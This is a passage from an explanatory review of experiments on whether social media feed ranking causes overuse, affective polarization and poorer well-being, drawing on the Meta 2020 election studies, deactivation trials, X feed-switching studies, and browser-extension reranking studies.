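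Another group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They used the apps 56 fewer minutes a day during the three weeks of payments, and still 12 fewer minutes a day six weeks after the payments stopped. Using the apps therefore seems to lead people to use them more later, which is one reason not to treat return visits as a sign of satisfaction.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no problems with self-control. This excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. Their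 stated preferences were therefore imperfect too, and understated the problem, because people strayed further from their plans than they expected.

This is good evidence that time spent is a poor measure of what people want. It is much weaker evidence about ranking, because the experiment limited whole apps, including browsers, and people use those apps for messages and work as well as feeds. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread across the major platforms, so the figure could be quite different now.

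Overuse also doesn't mean people would be better off without the apps. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of these self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Those estimates leave out some effects users have on each other. One person's overuse can draw in their friends, and someone may value an app highly only because everyone they know is on it.

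## Experiments that switched off the algorithm or the account

The polarization claim is about people's politics, which an app can leave unchanged even if they want to use it less. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to test the claim with outside academics by giving randomly chosen people a different feed. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose 15 more researchers. The first papers came out in July 2023, and others were still appearing in 2026.

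### Three changes to the feed

Three experiments altered people's feeds from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Participants took surveys before the change and again in November and December, while the new feeds were still running. In an essay on the results, Cunningham (2023) points out that people had spent an average of only about six weeks with the new feed when they answered the questions about polarization.

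Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). People who got it spent much less time on either platform and saw more political content. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half, while the share from sources that repeatedly post misinformation rose by more than two-thirds. This is mixed evidence on the amplification claim, because Facebook's ranking increased people's exposure to incivility but reduced their exposure to politics and untrustworthy sources.

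In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues also removed every reshared post from some people's Facebook feeds. Facebook's data scientists had warned that misinformation was unusually common among reshares, and removing reshares reduced how much people saw from untrustworthy sources. But it also removed a lot of ordinary political news, and participants without reshares knew less about recent events, by 0.07 standard deviations in Cunningham's summary.

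The third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the effects of echo chambers directly. It used a Facebook model that estimates each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). For half of the 23,377 participants, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, groups and pages on the participant's own side, including nonpolitical posts. It lowered these posts as far as it could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

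| Share of Facebook feed | Usual ranking | Chronological | No reshares | Like-minded sources lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |

None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization, and every estimate was smaller than 0.03 SD. People's positions on issues didn't become more moderate either. Nyhan and colleagues looked for effects in particular groups, such as conservatives or people with little knowledge of politics, and none of their 272 estimates was statistically significant. The largest of their eight main estimates was an increase in polarization. People who saw fewer like-minded posts favored their own side's candidates slightly more consistently, by 0.056 SD, though this could easily be chance.

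### How small an effect they could detect

The studies were large enough to detect small effects. If researchers split $N$ people into two equal groups, the smallest effect they have an 80% chance of detecting, in SD, is about

$$2.8 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}} \times \sqrt{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the final answers that people's earlier answers predict. With 23,377 people and no earlier answers, this comes to 0.037 SD. Nyhan and colleagues report 0.019 SD for affective polarization, which implies that the earlier answers predicted nearly three-quarters of the variation. Estimates for Facebook users in general are less precise, because the researchers had to give more weight to the kinds of people who seldom volunteer. For the chronological feed, the smallest detectable effect was 0.032 SD.

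Whether 0.03 SD is small depends on the comparison. Research by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, which Cunningham summarizes, found that the average American's gap in warmth between the parties grew from about 25 points in 1978 to 50 in 2020, or 1.08 SD. On that scale, 0.03 SD is about 0.7 points, which nobody would notice in a friend. But the national gap has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year. The experiments could therefore have missed an effect equal to a year's growth. (The conversion is rough, because it uses the spread of answers in 1978, and the experiments combined several questions into one measure.)

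Cunningham complains that the papers' titles and abstracts report no measurable effect without stating how large an effect the researchers had ruled out. He estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures, because the treatments were brief and partial and reached one person at a time. If so, a true effect of 0.03 SD in an experiment would mean a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. That is less than the whole rise in polarization since 1978, but at the average rate since then, polarization would have grown by only about 0.3 SD between 2006, when Facebook opened to the public, and 2020. The multiplier is a guess, and Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of the rise, so his argument shows only that these experiments can't rule it out.

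### Why a different feed may not change minds

In the like-minded experiment, the average person with the usual ranking saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. With the altered ranking, those figures fell to 255 and 92, a drop of 51 like-minded posts a day. Only about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed was political, and the figure was 14% in the comparison group for the chronological feed. At those rates, between four and seven of those 51 posts were political.

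People also get political news from television, radio, friends and other websites. Cunningham guesses that social media accounts for about a quarter of Americans' exposure to it. Even if all of that quarter came through Facebook, cutting like-minded posts by a third would remove only about 8% of the like-minded political news a person gets. The replacement posts were mostly neutral rather than good arguments from the other side. Participants also partly offset the change by engaging more often with the like-minded posts they still saw.

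The chronological feed raises a different problem because it changed several things at once. If seeing less incivility makes people warmer toward their opponents and seeing more politics makes them colder, the two effects could cancel out, and the experiment would show no change even though both were real. The result is still good evidence about what would happen over a few months if Facebook switched to a chronological feed, but it is weaker evidence about whether a ranking designed to reduce hostility would help.

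Guess said that ranking and viral sharing "substantially shape people's experience" on the platforms, but that the team found limited evidence of an effect on attitudes (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Another paper from July 2023, which followed political news among 208 million American Facebook users, supports the first claim. According to Iyer's summary, it found that the people who saw a story were less politically mixed than those who could have seen it, and those who engaged with it were less mixed still. That pattern reflects both the ranking and people's own choices.

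### Emergency measures in the middle of the study

After the vote on November 3, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that these changes undermine the chronological-feed study, which didn't report them. Anyone who reads that the ranked feed showed people less untrustworthy material will assume this was Facebook's normal ranking.

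Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of links to more than a thousand news sites, and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of that difference.

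A rough calculation suggests that the measures don't explain the whole difference. They could have affected about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut the untrustworthy share by 24% on those days, then without them the ranked feed would have had about 32% less of such content than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9%. Even if they had applied on all 91 days, the difference without them would still have been 22%. But the 24% comes from Bagchi and colleagues, who measured links to low-rated news sites, while the experiment counted all posts from accounts with a record of misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues also suspect that false claims surged around the election, in which case the measures reduced the share by more than 24%.

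The effect of the criticism on the attitude results is harder to calculate. If the usual ranking is more inflammatory than the one people had that November, the experiment may have understated ranking's effect on attitudes. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the system changed partway through the experiment, which is a more specific problem. The like-minded study seems less vulnerable to this criticism. The share of posts from like-minded sources stayed stable throughout in its comparison group, so the treatment created the intended difference. The posts may still have been less inflammatory than usual.

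### Meta's role

Meta paid for the research and supplied 12 of the co-authors on the chronological-feed paper, but it had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to Courthouse News. The academics took no money from the company. They registered their analysis plans before seeing the data and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

The project also appointed an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking", but wrote that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, an arrangement he called "independence by permission". According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, he also warned that the first papers might get the most attention even if later ones found larger effects.

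The safeguards make it unlikely that Meta hid an embarrassing result from these experiments, but they do less to stop it from influencing which experiments were run. None of the three altered feeds, for instance, changed the points that Facebook gave to comments and reactions, even though the company's internal documents had linked that scoring to divisive posts. The academics also depended on Meta's engineers to tell them how the system worked. Bagchi and colleagues add that researchers have to register their plans but platforms can change their algorithms without registering anything, so a company that knew it was under study could temporarily improve its ranking. They don't present evidence that Meta did this.

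### Three months in an election year

The researchers acknowledged that three months with a different feed might not undo any effects of using Facebook for years. A later experiment on X found that switching a ranked feed on can matter even when switching it off does not. Similarly, Nyhan and colleagues noted that increasing like-minded posts might have a stronger effect than reducing them, but for ethical reasons they tested only a reduction. They found no sign that results differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook. This is weak evidence against a large cumulative effect, because newer users might have responded differently if the platform's effects built up over the years.

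The autumn of 2020 was also an unusual time to test whether a feed changes people's politics, because Americans were hearing about Donald Trump and Joe Biden everywhere and most had made up their minds. The same feed might influence people more in a quiet year, or on an issue where they have no settled view.

Even in a longer experiment, people with a chronological feed would read posts by friends who had ranked feeds, and publishers would keep their old incentives. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that small effects on individual beliefs are therefore compatible with serious harm to the supply of information. This is a reason to study what people post as well as what they believe, but it isn't evidence that the harm to attitudes is large.

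### Fewer falsehoods and no political ads

Later papers from the Meta project have mostly found the same pattern. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts by repeat sources of misinformation from some people's feeds. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70% on both platforms, but the researchers found no effect on any planned outcome, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material.

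Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, gives more of the numbers in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Nearly 16,000 people took part. The median Facebook user got only 1.1% of their feed from untrustworthy sources, so the treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day. A change that small was unlikely to affect many people's beliefs. But 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of the material, and for the most exposed 2.5%, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. The estimates are less precise for heavy consumers, for whom an effect would matter most.

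Rizoiu also objects to the word "rare". A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, and everything they missed counted as trustworthy. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers caught. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so it could no longer carry out the treatment there.

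*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It removed political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen group on each platform for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and found no detectable effects on either. Campaigns had aimed most presidential ads at their own supporters, and fundraising ads were the most common kind, so many of the ads weren't meant to persuade anyone. The result is of little use for judging recommender systems, but it is another sign that American voters were hard to sway in 2020.

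### Paying people to leave

Other experiments have paid people to stop using a platform altogether. The largest was also part of the Meta project. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Both groups were paid to quit at first, so the comparison was between their next five weeks.

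Some people in the six-week group logged in anyway, on about 15% of days, compared with 90% in the other group. The researchers scaled up their estimates to allow for this. People who left Facebook spent about a quarter of the freed-up time on Instagram, other social apps and news apps. They also reported getting slightly less political information from television and news sites, perhaps because they had been seeing those outlets' stories on Facebook.

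Leaving either platform reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 SD, but neither estimate met the study's standard for statistical significance. For Facebook, the 95% confidence interval ran from almost zero to a reduction of 0.062 SD. The paper describes this as a precise estimate close to zero. However, it also reports that national polarization has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the best estimate for five weeks without Facebook equals about 18 months of growth, and the interval extends to nearly three years of growth. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with one that would matter if it lasted and reached everyone. The result for polarization on issues is clearer, because the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction.

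People who left Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower on a test of recent news, nearly a fifth of the difference between people with and without a college degree. They may have been slightly better at telling true stories from false ones circulating online. Fewer of them believed that fraudsters had cast millions of ballots, for example, but the overall improvement of 0.042 SD wasn't statistically significant. People who left either platform took part in politics less, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions, though they were about as likely to vote.

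In an earlier experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and other colleagues, people gave up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Other papers often cite it as proof that Facebook polarizes people, because an overall polarization index fell by 0.16 SD. Cunningham found that the largest change in the index came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which most researchers wouldn't call polarization. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues report that the 2018 experiment found a significant reduction of 0.10 SD in polarization on issues, but not in how people felt about the parties. They suggest that the difference from 2020 may come from the large amount of political news in a presidential election, or from the particular issues in each survey.

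### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

Quitting Facebook can also lower people's opinion of other ethnic groups. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found this among people who deactivated their accounts in a 2021 study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which fought a war along ethnic lines in the 1990s. The effect was stronger where most people belonged to the same group, according to *How do social media influence ethnic polarization*, published by CSMaP, the researchers' center at New York University. One explanation is that people in such places seldom meet anyone from another group, so leaving Facebook cut off some of the little contact they had.

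The same team tried again in Cyprus, which is also ethnically divided, and found no overall effect. CSMaP's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* reports that the mix of people participants knew offline did make a difference in part of the sample. The Bosnian result is therefore not a firm finding by itself, but it does show why researchers shouldn't assume that less social media always means less hostility. A Serb who leaves Facebook in an almost entirely Serb town may talk with other Serbs instead.

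### Mood, and what a deactivation can't test

The evidence on well-being is more consistent. The 2018 experiment and the studies in Bosnia and Cyprus all found that people were less anxious after leaving Facebook. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) combined questions about happiness, depression and anxiety from the 2020 experiment into one score. It improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and 0.041 SD for people who left Instagram. The larger effect would move the average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Another deactivation experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, also found that using Facebook lowered well-being.

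Meta had dismissed its own Project Mercury, in which people felt better after a week without Facebook, arguing that participants already believed the site was bad for them. The 2020 design partly answers this objection, because both groups agreed to quit and did so for at least a week. But participants still knew whether they were back on Facebook when they answered the questions, so their expectations may account for some of the improvement. They were also an unusual group, since Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and only about 1 in 530 ended up in the main analysis. People unwilling to leave Facebook for six weeks for $150 had dropped out before the experiment began.

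Even a perfect deactivation experiment would, like Project Mercury, test social media as a whole rather than the ranking, and its results would also depend on what people did with the time they saved. If ranking raised polarization by 0.05 SD and contact with varied acquaintances lowered it by the same amount, quitting would appear to have no effect on polarization. The improvement in mood could come from seeing fewer photos of other people's holidays, which a chronological feed would also show. Deactivation can show that a product harms its users on balance, but to attribute the harm to the ranking, researchers have to change only the ranking.

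### The trends that ranking would have to explain

Political hostility has not grown in the pattern we would expect if ranking were the main cause of polarization. It should have grown fastest after feeds became common, among the people who use them most, and in every country where they are popular. In the United States, the gap in warmth between the parties had been widening for decades before Facebook existed. Nearly all of the growth came from people feeling colder toward the other party, not warmer toward their own.

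The pattern across groups of Americans is just as hard to reconcile with the theory. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization had grown most between 1996 and 2012 in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, mainly older people. Their 2022 study of a dozen countries found that polarization had risen in some since the late 1970s and fallen in others, even though people in all of them use much the same platforms. These changes had no clear connection to internet access.

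Other causes fit the American timing better. White Southerners moved from the Democrats to the Republicans over several decades, and after 1968 the parties changed how they choose presidential candidates. Cunningham also cites a 2017 estimate that cable news could explain an increase in polarization about as large as the actual one between 2000 and 2008. Conservative talk shows make up about half of the 20 most popular radio programs in the United States. Cunningham concludes that social media probably doesn't account for most of the rise in polarization.

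These comparisons also have weaknesses. The data by age end in 2012, when YouTube had only just stopped ranking by clicks and fewer older Americans were on Facebook. People who never go online can still be affected by angry posts, since cable hosts build segments around them and relatives repeat them. A feed might do more damage in a country with two hostile parties than in one where several parties have to form coalitions, which would explain why the same software had different results. And a national trend can stay steady while one cause replaces another.

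So the trends are strong evidence that ranking is not the main cause of a rise that began in the 1970s, but much weaker evidence about how much ranking has added since. At the average rate, American polarization would have grown by about 0.17 SD between 2012 and 2020. Ranking could have caused half of that growth without a noticeable change in the national trend, and its effect over any three months would have been far too small for the Meta experiments to detect.

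## Experiments run without the platforms

The Meta experiments mostly took something away from people who had used Facebook or Instagram for years, and the academics depended on Meta to make the changes. Other researchers have since worked without the platforms' help. Some paid people to change a setting in the app, while others built browser extensions that reorder or hide posts. These methods let researchers try changes that a company might refuse to test, but on far fewer people.

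### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023 X let its users choose between the ranked For You tab and the Following tab, which was then chronological. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to run an experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks that summer. 4,965 people completed the study.

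About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could run two comparisons. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who didn't. They made the reverse comparison among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
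|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

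Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The sizes are uncertain, though. With about 600 people in each group, 5.5 points is about 33 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The strongest evidence comes from an index of all the questions about policy and current events, which moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction when people switched the algorithm on. If the algorithm had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

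The two groups probably do differ, although a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other wouldn't be enough to show it. The switching-off comparison included three times as many people, so its estimates are more precise, and its index moved by only 0.02 SD, in the wrong direction for a reversal. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between the two results is about three times its standard error, which would seldom happen by chance.

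The feed changed opinions on particular issues without making people noticeably more hostile to the other side. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization moved by less than 0.005 SD after either switch. For people who switched the algorithm on, an effect larger than about 0.04 SD appears unlikely.

This supports the polarization claim if people already on the right moved further right. A shift to the right among moderates would make the country more conservative but not more polarized. Gauthier and colleagues found the effects mainly among Republicans and independents, and the change in views about Trump mainly among his more loyal supporters, which suggests that people on the right became more extreme. But they warn that the sample is too small to compare such groups reliably.

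### Why switching it off did nothing

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. They collected the first 100 posts on each tab from several hundred participants. The algorithm showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations than the chronological feed did, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

They also checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Posts from the newly followed accounts then appeared in the chronological tab as well. After the seven weeks, about 24% of posts there came from conservative accounts, compared with 15% for people who had never switched. The two groups' chronological tabs had not differed at the start.

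Someone who turns off the algorithm therefore keeps a feed that the algorithm helped to build. The same was probably true in the Meta study. Its chronological feed removed the ranking but kept the pages, groups and accounts that participants had joined or followed over years of recommendations. Facebook may be less affected than X, since many people's Facebook friends are people they know offline.

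This weakens the Meta null result as evidence against the polarization claim, but doesn't make it evidence for the claim. Hostility toward the other party stayed the same even when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on. Anyone who thinks X's ranking makes partisans more hostile to each other has to argue that seven weeks was too short, or that the ranking had already increased hostility among people who had chosen the chronological feed.

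Existing differences between the two groups may also explain the asymmetry. People on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, since the algorithm was X's default. They were slightly older than people on the algorithmic feed, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these and similar characteristics and the asymmetry remained, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. For example, people who want control over what they read may react differently when paid to give it up.

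The researchers randomized the feed but not the follows, so it is plausible but not demonstrated that the newly followed accounts changed people's opinions. A further experiment could settle this by turning the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, and removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of them. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the accounts would be the cause.

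The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm leaned right. Elon Musk had owned X since the previous autumn, and Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content years before he bought the company. Russell's argument depends on the shift coming from a system pursuing clicks, but an owner who wants a conservative feed could produce the same result on purpose.

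### Turning hostility up and down

Another team changed one ingredient of the feed and left the rest of X's algorithm alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the presidential election. (The journal Science published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.)

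Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server as the page loaded. There, a language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as animosity toward the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the page, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other experiment with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The control groups saw the feed X gave them.

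People who saw less hostility rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-degree thermometer, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the national trend. Both results are only just statistically significant, but they come from separate groups of people and are in the predicted directions, so chance is a less likely explanation for both together than for either alone.

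In short surveys in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling 5 points less angry and nearly 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. These differences had disappeared by the day after the experiment. The change in warmth was still present that day, but nobody measured it later.

About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The extension left every post available to anyone who scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything", citing concerns about censorship.

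The treatments had no significant effect on visits, likes or reposts, which might encourage a platform to copy the milder version. But the study was too small to offer much reassurance, since even a doubling could have been chance. People shown extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than nonpolitical ones. If that holds more widely, a feed could become more hostile just because its ranking favors political posts.

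### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which CHAI announced in January 2024, tested five new rankings at once. From September 2024 to February 2025, its browser extension changed the feeds of people using Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. The 2026 paper, led by Jonathan Stray, analyzes data from 9,386 participants, 2,729 of them in the control group.

The organizers chose two of the rankings themselves and the other three through the contest. Several used "bridging" content, posts that might help opposing groups understand each other. The effects below are in standard deviations, except for the last column, which gives minutes a day on X. A dagger marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

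| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Reported experiences | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Bridging, less toxicity | Did the same and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a Democrat taking a conservative position | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† |
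| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† |
| Added news | Inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 |

Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The measure combined the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. This equals two and a half years of the national trend, but it falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, so the real change could be zero.

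The Challenge's 1.5 degrees and Piccardi's 2.1 measure different things, though CHAI's paper calls them similar. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, while the Challenge measured the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party. People in the Challenge became slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, by about the same amount, so the part comparable with Piccardi's result is probably less than one degree.

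The individual rankings are hard to tell apart. Each comparison with the control group could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more, and all five estimates are smaller. When a study can barely detect an effect, the estimates that pass the significance test tend to be too large, so the news ranking may be no better than the others, even though it tops the table.

Most of the other outcomes didn't move. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds had extra news in them. (General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, on a secondary measure.)

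People's reported experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The survey asked whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The decline came mainly from the news and stereotype rankings. These added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant. This suggests that a less hostile feed isn't necessarily a better one. A platform that used only the polarization score would have picked the news ranking, which did worst on experience.

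The paper's pooled estimates show time spent falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rising by 0.32 on X. Those figures deserve some caution, because they are nearly identical to the estimates for the two bridging rankings alone, and the paper doesn't explain why. A simple average of all five rankings would put the rise on X at about 0.13 minutes. The separate results for each ranking are a better guide. On X, the ranking that lowered toxicity increased time spent by about 16%, while the diverse approval ranking reduced it by about as much.

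Outsiders raised use of X on desktop computers with an extension that showed people fewer insults. This is surprising because critics of engagement-based ranking often assume that a platform has to give up engagement to reduce hostility. X seems to have been getting less engagement than it could have, at least on desktop computers. The extension couldn't measure phone use, so some of the extra minutes may have come from people using their phones less.

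### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Warwick, tested whether people would feel better if toxic posts vanished. The study used an extension that hid any post or comment on Facebook, X or Reddit that software predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. This cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to almost zero.

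After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD worse than in the control group. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either of two standard questionnaires rose by 12 percentage points. The effect was similar during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round in mid-2025, when there was no campaign.

Half of the control group had no posts hidden, and the other half had a share similar to the treatment group's hidden at random. Random hiding made no difference, so the harm didn't come from gaps in the feed.

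The researchers think the extension cut people off from each other. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD among those who no longer saw the toxic posts. The effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around topics. The software counts a cousin's furious post as toxic, but someone who reads it also learns what the cousin is upset about. Much of the hidden political material came from the participants' own side, so they may also have felt that fewer others shared their views.

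If this is right, some of the engagement with the toxic posts that engagement-based ranking promotes may reflect a real need for company or for taking part in an argument. That complicates the proxy claim, which implies that people would be better off without those posts.

There are reasons to wait for a replication. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis. The effect is surprisingly large, more than twice the improvement that Allcott and colleagues found when people gave up Facebook. The Challenge's ranking that lowered toxicity left well-being unchanged, with a margin of error of about 0.05 SD either way. The two studies used different questionnaires, and moving an angry post down the page is a milder change than hiding it. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but so might chance in the smaller study. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues are reporting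 political attitudes separately, so their paper doesn't show whether the lonelier participants also became less hostile.

### A platform's algorithm or an invented one

Only Gauthier and colleagues tested a company's own algorithm. They measured the combined effect of everything that differed between X's two tabs in the summer of 2023, including the extra entertainment and the missing news, so they can't tell which difference mattered, and their result may not apply to X today. The other three teams designed their own changes to the feed. They can say more about causes because they knew exactly what they had changed, but their results don't show how much damage the existing ranking does.

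Gauthier and colleagues directly tested how X's ranking affects attitudes and found no effect on hostility, although two other findings, taken together, would predict one. The audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed contained more partisan hostility than a chronological one, and Piccardi's experiment suggests that hostile posts make people colder toward the other party.

All three findings could still be true. Piccardi's extension cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while switching to a chronological feed probably cuts it by much less. If the switch cut exposure by a fifth and the effect on attitudes were proportional, people would become about half a degree warmer toward the other party, a change that Gauthier's experiment was too small to detect.

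But the effects in Piccardi's own study don't look proportional. A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91% reduction. The inserted posts may have been unusually potent, since the extension chose ones that matched the reader's politics. Or the two estimates may be too imprecise to compare. If small increases in hostility matter that much, it's harder to see why seven weeks of X's algorithm made no difference.

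An invented ranking is still useful for deciding what to do. For a platform that wants to reduce polarization, finding an alternative that works matters more than knowing whether the current ranking caused the problem, because an alternative can help even if it didn't. The Challenge's results are evidence for a modest remedy, but they don't show how much the current rankings are to blame.

### Who took part, and who stayed

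Browser extensions don't work inside phone apps, which is where most people use social media. Piccardi's participants had to use X only through its website. The Challenge recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, but it couldn't alter what they saw on their phones. That probably made its effects smaller than if a platform had changed everyone's feed. Desktop users may also differ from other people, since more of them sit at a computer all day. Gauthier's participants could follow instructions on any device, but the researchers mostly relied on participants' own reports of whether they did. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned tab always or most of the time.

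Recruitment was hard even with funding. The Challenge's companies screened more than 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. Just over half of those kept it for a week and completed a survey. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January 2025. The whole effort cost over $400,000, and for a few weeks the organizers used up most of the capacity of the American market research industry.

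In the Challenge and the Warwick study, people left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so the groups remained comparable. In Gauthier's study, people who had to change tabs were slightly more likely to quit, but the results held in a test that allowed for selective dropout. Even when dropout is balanced, people who tolerate an unfamiliar extension for months may respond differently from everyone else.

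A program that rated posts for the stereotype ranking broke on January 12, 2025, during the final survey, and the extension served old posts until the end of the month. A platform's engineers would have fixed it sooner, and they could have ranked thousands of candidate posts instead of the roughly 50 that the extension could intercept.

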